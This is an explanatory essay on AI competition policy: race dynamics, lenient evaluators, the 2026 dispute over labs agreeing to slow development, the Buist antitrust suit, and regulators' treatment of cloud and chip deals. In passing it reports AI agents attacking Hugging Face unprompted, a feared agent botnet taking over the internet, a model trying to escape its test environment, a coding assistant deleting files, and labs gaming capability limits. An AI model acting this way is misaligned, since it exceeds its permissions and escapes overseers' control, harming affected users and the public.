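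Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that increase means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. The first competitor had about three times the average effect. Sites that tested only their own fleets, such as police garages, had no customers to lose, and their pass rate did not rise with the number of neighbours. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

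Still, competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A typical New York garage had only one or two close competitors, so a local monopoly would have prevented little of the fraud.

Exhaust tests resemble catastrophic risk from AI in that the customer gains from leniency while other people bear the harm. They are an even closer parallel to the private evaluations that Amodei and the FRONTIER Act would rely on. If developers could choose their evaluator, evaluators would compete for their business by being lenient, much as the garages did. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar result for credit ratings, which became more generous after a third agency entered the market.

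Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by fitting its cars with devices that recognised a test and changed how the engine ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked this kind of cheating to fiercer competition, measured by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models on sale.

Research on banks is more divided. The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that American banks took more risks as competition increased, because a bank with a protected, profitable business has more to lose by failing. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló answered in 2005 that banks with market power charge higher interest, which pushes their borrowers into riskier ventures. Thorsten Beck, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and reported in 2006 that crises were less likely where a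 few banks dominated, but more likely where regulation restricted competition. A market with a few large banks that new ones could challenge may therefore be safer than either a protected monopoly or a market with many weak competitors.

### When each effect dominates

Competition improves safety when customers can recognise a dangerous product, would suffer the harm themselves and can switch to a competitor. Most everyday faults of AI meet these conditions. A company whose coding assistant deletes its files will try another one, so the developer has more reason to fix the problem than a monopolist would.

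Competition makes products more dangerous when the harm falls on outsiders, nobody can see it in advance, and the first company to finish gets most of the reward. Loss of control and engineered pandemics fit this description well. The size of the lead also matters. A developer that is years ahead has time to wait, but one that is three months ahead may not feel able to spend two months on tests.

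An antitrust policy can therefore make AI safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. Stopping Google or Microsoft from favouring its own AI products would help users and barely affect the race to build more capable models. Financing a fifth frontier developer might intensify that race. Nvidia's high chip prices act like a tax on compute, and if new competitors lowered them, every lab could train larger models sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of advanced AI, though the effect on risk depends on the size of the market.

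### Whether standards remove the conflict

An enforceable standard helps because no company loses customers by taking a precaution that its rivals must take too, but how much it helps depends on what it covers. Gan calculated that if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also limited the pace of research, the chance would fall to 4%.

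Like most existing AI laws, the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 requires plans, tests and reports but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. One lab slowing down alone wouldn't solve the problem either. If one of the three labs in his model slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the other two would slow only a little, and the risk would still be 57%.

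Gan's common rule stretches 18 months of progress over almost six years, so a limit on speed would have to be severe to achieve the same result. If governments would tolerate a delay of at most 12 months, the best rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Such a rule would also have to bind foreign developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks other countries won't adopt comparable ones.

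Enforcement is also difficult. New York had a clear legal limit on faulty cars and a cheap test for them, yet garages still evaded the rules. AI regulators have no agreed test for loss of control. They could at least assign evaluators to developers, so that no evaluator gains business by being lenient. They could also inspect the models companies use internally as well as those they sell.

Under such a standard, governments could welcome new frontier developers without much fear that each would make the others less careful. More developers would still mean more places where an accident or theft could happen, and companies would still compete on whatever the standard left out. Without such a standard, adding frontier developers probably increases catastrophic risk, while making it easier for customers to leave a bad product does not.

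## The 2026 fight over letting AI labs agree to slow down

According to the race models, a single limit on all labs would reduce the risk of catastrophe far more than restraint by any one lab. No government has set such a limit, so in 2026 the leading labs proposed to work one out among themselves. People who put catastrophic risk first saw this as the most useful promise rivals could make, but to competition lawyers it looked like a cartel, because the companies selling the best AI would be agreeing to improve it more slowly.

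### From a staff letter to a lawsuit

By June, Anthropic had said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favour of "pacing the frontier". Earlier in the year, some senators working on the legal obstacle to such coordination had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

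On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

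Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that the second step was "legally challenging". He asked for government mediation and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

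Altman replied to the essay the same day, agreeing on the need for pacing and saying OpenAI would admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed by that night, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had objected to the idea two days before the essay (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, 2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued.

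President Trump and David Sacks rejected the idea. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

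The president instead offered the commitment signed at the White House on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026) summed up the commitment's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

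In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, though he still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

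None of this has changed the law. By mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so no exemption from it had taken effect. No one had reported a ruling in the consumers' case either.

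### Why a slowdown can be illegal

An ordinary cartel sells less to charge more. Labs that agreed to slow down could sell as many subscriptions as before, but customers would get a worse product than competition would have given them. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and a year of competition would make the model 50% more useful. If an agreement limits the improvement to 25%, the price of a given amount of usefulness is 20% higher than it would have been, even though the subscription still costs $20.

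The Justice Department has treated an agreement to slow innovation as a cartel offence before. In 1969 it sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation against smog, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An American exemption would not protect the labs from similar cases in other countries where they sell.

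Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as a per se offence, but whether they would treat a slowdown this way depends on its design. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger.

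If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a lab that stops alone mostly changes who is in the lead. A formal agreement to stop together risks being held illegal per se. As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work. He also points out that in any such scheme, the firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also prove to a court that rivals made an agreement.

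Courts don't treat every agreement between rivals as per se illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court examined the effects of an output limit because teams can't offer a league without agreeing on some things. AI labs would struggle to use that argument because each can build and sell a model without the others.

Even a court that weighed benefits against harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, from 1978. The society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it makes competition work better, but not by arguing that competition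 is bad for their industry.

This is a much bigger obstacle to a slowdown than to shared testing. When labs adopt the same test for bioweapons knowledge, customers can compare their models more easily, which is good for competition. Labs that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous are making the engineers' argument that competition threatens safety. They could reply that a building's owner can choose a careful engineer, while the victims of an engineered pandemic have no such choice, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for reasons like this. But the Court said in 1978 that an industry with special reasons to avoid competition should ask Congress for an exemption. Whatever Amodei's motives, his request for a waiver followed that route.

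### What labs may already do together

Many kinds of safety cooperation need no exemption. Rivals can write technical standards through an independent body, as makers of electrical equipment do, and courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. This can go wrong, as it did in the 1980s when makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The steel makers argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but it was also cheaper than steel. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from antitrust liability. Closed AI developers could similarly use a safety standard to exclude open-weight models if they controlled the vote.

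Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. A favourable letter gives some reassurance but doesn't stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing. Until December 2024 companies also had official guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) notes that Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance.

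Congress has created partial exemptions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses, instead of the usual triple damages. It would suit joint experiments on controlling AI, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 cybersecurity law exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. It might cover a warning that an AI agent had escaped and was attacking servers, though Felstead thinks Congress should say so explicitly.

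A broader exemption already exists in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Using it to hold back a product would stretch the law's purpose, and would require a president who wants the agreement.

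President Trump's signature on the September accord doesn't give the labs antitrust immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had fixed prices were not immune, even if officials knew about the scheme and tacitly approved it. The accord itself creates little antitrust risk because it doesn't limit the pace of development. But if the labs secretly added such a limit, the president's approval wouldn't protect them.

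Miller concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about testing, reporting accidents and protecting models from theft. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 without an exemption. But the protections for research and standards don't cover a binding slowdown. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, since companies don't conspire with their competitors by obeying the same law.

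### The case against the labs

The consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business) of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they claim this made their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

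The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and alleges that the companies made their agreement "in public". It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew of the legal danger, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs sensibly don't allege that the safety fears are fake. After the engineers' case, a sincere fear of competition is no defence, and alleging insincerity would require them to prove what Amodei really believes.

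The agreement is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest a real agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. Altman agreed that the labs "need to pace the frontier", but he named no speed, start date or penalty. His one definite promise was to admit evaluators, and admitting them doesn't reduce output. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is more damaging, because it suggests private talks. But the labs may have discussed only tests or security, and the plaintiffs would need evidence that the labs also discussed how fast to improve their models.

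Asking for a waiver is poor evidence of guilt, because a company that believes it needs permission may be waiting to get it before acting. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court set out in 1961, rivals may also lobby the government together, even for a law that would harm competition. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Altman's statement helps the plaintiffs more than Amodei's does, although Altman could have meant cooperation that is already legal.

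A customer seeking damages must also show a loss, whereas a prosecutor in a per se case doesn't need to show that prices rose. The complaint came six days after Amodei's essay, which was hardly enough time for anyone to receive a worse model, and the labs continued to release better ones that autumn. To calculate damages, an economist would have to estimate how good ChatGPT would have been without an agreement, then put a price on the difference.

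A weak suit can still discourage cooperation. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreement reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5% for a year. Each subscriber lost $12, so triple damages come to $360 million, not counting any claims by businesses. The labs can afford that, but their lawyers would worry about years of litigation and having to hand over internal messages. Those worries could make the labs more cautious about joint testing too, unless the court clearly distinguishes joint testing from an agreement on speed.

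### Who wants an exemption

Hanley and Rao, who write from the Open Markets side, consider the exemption a ruse, but they offer a structure for safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They think the labs can discuss safety now without an exemption from antitrust law, and that government should set the limits on AI development. Altman's statement gives their distrust some basis, because a company that says it will go ahead without an exemption weakens its own case for needing one.

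Ferguson's objection is less persuasive, because it is consistent to want both regulation and an exemption if regulation will take years and the danger may arrive sooner. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) says the prospects for legislation depend partly on the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January. Ferguson would have a better point if the labs used an exemption as a reason to oppose a binding law, since they might then control both what the limit is and how it is enforced.

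Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants clearer antitrust rules without a general exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter cooperation even when it is plainly beneficial. In his later work, he proposes new guidelines for safety research and a change to the joint-research law that would allow temporary, reviewable limits on output tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. He also accepts that concentration in the AI industry is a real problem and that regulators are right to distrust agreements between competitors.

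The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing new capabilities. The most common answer was that no exemption is necessary but guidance would help. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another did not trust the developers' incentives and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. At least one thought explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

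The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published no counts, so the poll can't show how the whole profession would divide. The poll's second option also combined an exemption with guidance, which are very different remedies. Agencies can use guidance to explain how they will treat a joint test, but guidance can't protect a slowdown from private lawsuits, and one respondent warned that agencies lack the authority to trade competition for safety. Someone could therefore agree with most of the panel and still conclude that a binding slowdown requires an act of Congress.

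### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The charge of "moat-digging" holds only if a slowdown would keep the leaders ahead, and that depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the best follower is three months behind the leaders, roughly Raschka's figure for open-weight models, and would advance at the same speed without a slowdown.

| Design | What happens to the three-month lead |
|---|---|
| All developers halve their pace | It grows to six months |
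| Only the leaders halve their pace | Followers catch up after six months |
| The leaders stop at a fixed level of capability | Followers catch up after three months |

In the first design, the gap in quality stays the same but a follower takes twice as long to close it. The leader can charge a high price for its newest model for six months instead of three, so this design does resemble a moat. The other two designs help followers unless those followers depend on the leaders' published research or on distillation, in which case they will slow down too.

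Amodei says he wants the second design. In his August reply to Baker, preserved in The Code/X Archive, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would affect the pace of "the very best models" without constraining developers who are catching up. He added that this would hurt the leading labs' business interests. But in his September essay he promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both can be true only if he meant that no leading lab would lose ground to another, because a leader that slows down while Moonshot doesn't will lose some of its advantage over Moonshot.

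Leading labs could gain from a slowdown in other ways. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that they may be sincere but thinks they would find the extra time strategically useful. A lab that replaces its best model less often can earn more from each one before paying for the next. Anthropic had just reported two profitable quarters in a row, as Karpf noted, so it was well placed to benefit. Innovation cartels usually form for this reason. Each member saves on research without fearing that a rival will use the pause to overtake it.

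Rising training costs may force weaker companies out of the frontier market, and a slowdown that held those costs down could let more of them stay. The market might then have more companies competing less intensely. An antitrust authority that watched only market shares would miss the harm from weaker competition.

OpenAI's November proposal is closest to the third design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so better models have lower scores. No lab could go below a set score until it had shown adequate safeguards. Labs that were behind could keep advancing until they reached the same limit.

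On 4 December Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling study and now works at Anthropic, published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If he is right, a lab could comply with the limit while its models became better at hacking or research. The limit would then fail as a safety measure and favour whichever lab was best at reinforcement learning.

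The proposal is also easier to attack in court than anything the labs said in September. A common ceiling on product quality is a much more definite restraint than a shared wish to slow down, and Altman and Brockman openly suggested it to their competitors. There is no agreement until labs accept a limit, but if a lab publicly replied that it accepted a particular score, that could supply the agreement that the *Buist* complaint lacks.

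It also matters who decides whether a safeguard is adequate. Suppose three labs have reached the limit and satisfied an evaluator they chose together, and a fourth lab arrives a year later with an unfamiliar design. If the first three can influence the evaluator's decision, a limit that once let followers catch up becomes a barrier to entry at the most profitable point in the market.

### Separating safety work from collusion

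A cartel profits by producing less, so a good test of a safety agreement is what its members do with the resources they save. If labs slow down and spend less, the delay hurts customers and the savings go to shareholders. Labs save nothing by slowing down if a rule requires them to spend the computing power on safety research that they would have spent on capability research. Evaluators with employee-like access could check whether labs follow such a rule, because they would see how a lab uses its computers as well as how its models score on tests.

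Labs also shouldn't learn more about each other than safety requires. An evaluator could tell a government agency that a model had failed a cyberattack test without telling rivals the model's training methods, cost or release date. If other labs needed a warning, the agency could describe the danger without naming the product. Rivals would have no safety reason to discuss subscription prices, customers, salaries or chip purchases.

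Any limit should have a specific trigger and an end date. A lab that agrees to "stop training until this model no longer tries to escape its test environment" knows what it has to fix, while an agreement to "advance at a responsible pace" could last as long as it suited the leading labs. If the limit expired automatically after, say, six months, they would have to justify an extension with new evidence, although some dangers might take longer than that to fix.

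Labs behind the leaders should remain unrestricted below the limit and have the same rights as the leaders once they reach it, including the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that would also make licensing fairer. New labs should also be able to comment before the first agreement takes effect, because later entrants rarely get a say in rules the incumbents have already written.

Punishment is the hardest part to leave to the labs. Without penalties, labs would be tempted to cheat on a slowdown, but a group of rivals that can cut off a member's chips or cloud access has dangerous power over that member. A public agency could impose the penalties instead. But if the agency also sets the trigger and judges the evidence, the labs' agreement adds very little, and Congress might as well make the limit law.

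A narrow exemption would still be useful until such a law passes. Congress could require officials to attend the labs' meetings and publish a record, and could exclude any discussion of prices or customers from the exemption. Rather than grant full immunity, it could also limit damages to customers' actual losses, as it did for joint research. The labs would have less to fear from an honest mistake, but would still owe damages if they used safety as an excuse for a cartel.

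These conditions wouldn't bind Moonshot or any other developer outside the agreement. If the leading American labs slowed down for a year, a Chinese lab three months behind could pass them, and the race would continue. To address this, Amodei proposes combining talks with China and controls on chip exports. Even a slowdown designed to let followers catch up could reduce competition, because the export controls would hold back those most likely to do so.

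## What antitrust can and cannot do about AI

Antitrust law is the main legal check on the power of AI companies and their suppliers, but it also makes it risky for labs to slow down together. It has changed little in AI so far, partly because American courts have narrowed the rules against unfair methods of competition. As a result, some plausible complaints about AI companies would probably fail.

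### Complaints that courts would reject

One antitrust complaint is predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out a competitor and then raising prices. As Narechania and Sitaraman explain, the Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant could probably recover its losses afterwards. Courts also tend to compare the price with the cost of supplying one more unit. An AI developer could pass that test if its prices covered the cost of running its model, even if they would never cover the cost of training it. It could also argue that competition from open-weight models a few months behind the frontier would prevent anyone from keeping prices high long enough to recover the losses.

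A second complaint concerns price squeezes. Suppose a cloud company charges a rival developer $8 for the compute needed to generate a million tokens, and sells its own model's output for $9. If the rival spends another $2 per million tokens, it loses $1 on every million it sells at $9. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by internet providers against AT&T, holding that a company with no duty to supply its rivals need not leave them a profit margin, provided its own retail price isn't predatory.

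The essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must let rivals use something they need and can't reproduce, would not help much either. The Supreme Court has never adopted it, and no single cloud company has a monopoly, so a lab that Amazon turned away could go to Microsoft.

Private lawsuits are also unlikely to fill the gap. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that the companies with the best evidence often depend on the firm they would have to sue. They therefore want rules that apply before anyone has proved harm.

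### Separating clouds and chips from models

Structural separation bars a company from owning businesses at two layers of the supply chain. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a cloud company would have no model of its own to favour. They leave open whether to separate chips from cloud computing, since integrating them might be useful. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further, with options that include making the big technology firms sell their cloud businesses, keeping model developers out of related AI markets, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. The last option would affect Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

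Separation is harder to enforce than it looks, because a company can have a stake in a forbidden business without running it. Narechania and Sitaraman's historical example is less encouraging than they suggest. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. Three years later the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. A ban on cloud companies owning labs would have the same weakness unless it also covered minority stakes, revenue shares and promises to use one provider's cloud, which is the form Amazon's tie to Anthropic already takes.

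The rule would also need a market-share threshold. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each have a small share of the cloud market. A ban on every company that sells both cloud computing and models would force out these newcomers along with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Applying the ban only to cloud companies with more than, say, 10% of the market would spare the newcomers.

### Equal access, switching and public compute

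A non-discrimination duty lets a company stay in two businesses, such as cloud computing and AI models, but requires it to treat outsiders as it treats itself. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* takes railways, telecommunications and utilities as its models for this duty. A cloud company would publish its prices and charge its own model team the same amounts. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separating the businesses where possible, because a non-discrimination duty requires regulators to inspect individual deals or wait for complaints from customers who fear retaliation.

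Equal treatment is harder to define when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can supply a million chips and customers want two million, it could charge everyone the same price and fill orders in the sequence they arrived, or give each customer half of what it ordered. A regulator would have to choose between a queue, which favours companies that ordered early, and halving every order, which favours those that asked for more than they needed.

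Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers. American telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers when they switch, and Narechania and Sitaraman suggest similar rules for cloud computing and a common interface for AI models. The need is greater in cloud computing, since software developers can already change models with little effort. The EU's Data Act bans charges for switching cloud providers, including egress fees, from January 2027.

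One proposal for data would require competitors to use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own data and passes on the changes to the model instead of the data. A newcomer would then benefit from information that only established companies hold. But rivals that all improve the same model have less reason to compete on quality, and any flaw in it would affect all of them.

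Governments can also supply compute themselves. In 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of what customers now spend on cloud infrastructure. The resource could help university researchers a great deal but would hardly affect Amazon's prices. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote in the final version of their article that a public cloud would increase competition only "marginally". They also warned that if the government just rented servers from the leading cloud companies, it would strengthen those companies. They proposed instead a cooperative cloud owned by the universities, non-profits or companies that use it, so that any profit goes back to the users.

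### Licensing as an antimonopoly tool

In the October 2023 draft of their article, Narechania and Sitaraman included licensing among the tools against monopoly, although its opponents say it would create an AI monopoly. They gave three reasons why governments restrict entry to an industry. Licences for pilots and nuclear plants protect the public. Limits on entry can prevent ruinous duplication, such as the parallel lines that American railways built before going bankrupt or merging. And a company that must serve everyone at regulated prices may need protection from rivals that take only the profitable customers.

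The draft suggested approval rules for some foundation models, similar to those for medical AI. It also suggested licensing rules that would make cloud companies identify their customers and ensure that model developers had checks for safety, fair prices and equal access.

The published version dropped this subsection, so the final programme doesn't include a general licence for developers. It still suggests licensing users of clouds or models to keep AI away from bad actors, and admits that compliance could raise barriers to entry.

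Even so, the draft shows that someone can favour both licensing and antimonopoly policy. A traditional utility licence limits who may enter the market, but it also controls what the holder may charge and whom it must serve. A safety licence on its own restricts entry without giving customers these protections. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed pairing licences with powers against abuse of market dominance.

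### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The labs had committed to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies had gained consultation or control rights and access to confidential technical and business information. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, and more expensive for the labs to change providers. The study supports Khan's account of how power spreads between layers, but staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

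Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined five deals and blocked none.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024, outside merger rules | Microsoft had too little influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024, cleared | The hiring deal counted as a merger but did not threaten competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024, outside merger rules | Anthropic's British business was too small |
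| Google–Anthropic | November 2024, outside merger rules | Google had too little influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025, outside merger rules | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control |

The authority assessed harm to competition only in the Inflection case. It decided the others on whether it had jurisdiction, so they are not evidence that the partnerships were harmless. The Inflection decision also set a useful precedent, because the authority treated hiring a team, together with licensing its technology, as a merger.

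The American search case has had more practical effect. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini AI app. He also ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. He refused to make it sell Chrome. The Justice Department had at first wanted Google to give up its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but dropped that request before the hearing. Google and the department appealed in early 2026.

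European authorities have concentrated on companies that control access to customers or content. In late 2025 the European Commission opened inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. It also began investigating Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. Italy's authority moved fastest, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend terms that would keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp while it investigated. Meta had announced the terms about two months earlier.

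### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face will test whether regulators can use merger control in time. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang said that more than 18 million people used the platform to share over three million models. He promised that it would remain open to every model developer, support rival chips and clouds, and not require Nvidia's hardware.

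Justice Department officials have asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt competitors, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia could hurt competitors without breaking Huang's promises. For example, Hugging Face might support AMD's chips but make each new model work well on Nvidia's a few weeks earlier. Nvidia might also learn from the platform's hosting business which customers were trying rival hardware.

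The promises may also depend on who runs Nvidia. Huang lost his job as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said the upheaval had not derailed the plan. But if the promises do depend on who is in charge, competitors can't rely on them for ten years, whereas a court order or a binding settlement would survive a change of management.

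As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. The Justice Department has not announced a decision. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that the department's Nvidia inquiry also covers earlier purchases, including SchedMD, whose open-source software allocates work on supercomputers. Reviewing these purchases together makes sense because each may be harmless on its own while the series gives Nvidia control of the software that people use with any chip. The department is also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and other processors. A non-discrimination duty on chip suppliers would directly forbid this practice.

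The FTC sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia abandoned the deal about two months later. The European Commission can sometimes review a deal that falls below its turnover test if a member state refers it. In 2024, it reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai after a referral from Italy and cleared it without conditions. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

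### Why enforcement falls short

Companies can design deals to avoid merger review. American law requires advance notice of large purchases of shares or assets, but a company that licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders may buy neither. Nvidia made such a deal, worth $20 billion, with the chip start-up Groq. Stan writes that officials were reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. Congress could cover such deals by requiring notice whenever a large company gains most of a rival's key staff or technology, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. The AI Now Institute wants stricter scrutiny of partnerships as well as mergers.

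Investigations are also slow. The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden. French officials searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and nearly three years later the French authority said its investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In that time, an AI developer may have replaced its best model several times. Temporary orders like Italy's are faster, but they work best when a company has done something specific that an authority can suspend, and they can't create a rival to Nvidia.

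Large companies can also defend themselves on national security grounds, by arguing that weakening an American leader would help China. The Justice Department declined to discuss the Hugging Face deal with reporters, but said it would keep prioritising the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

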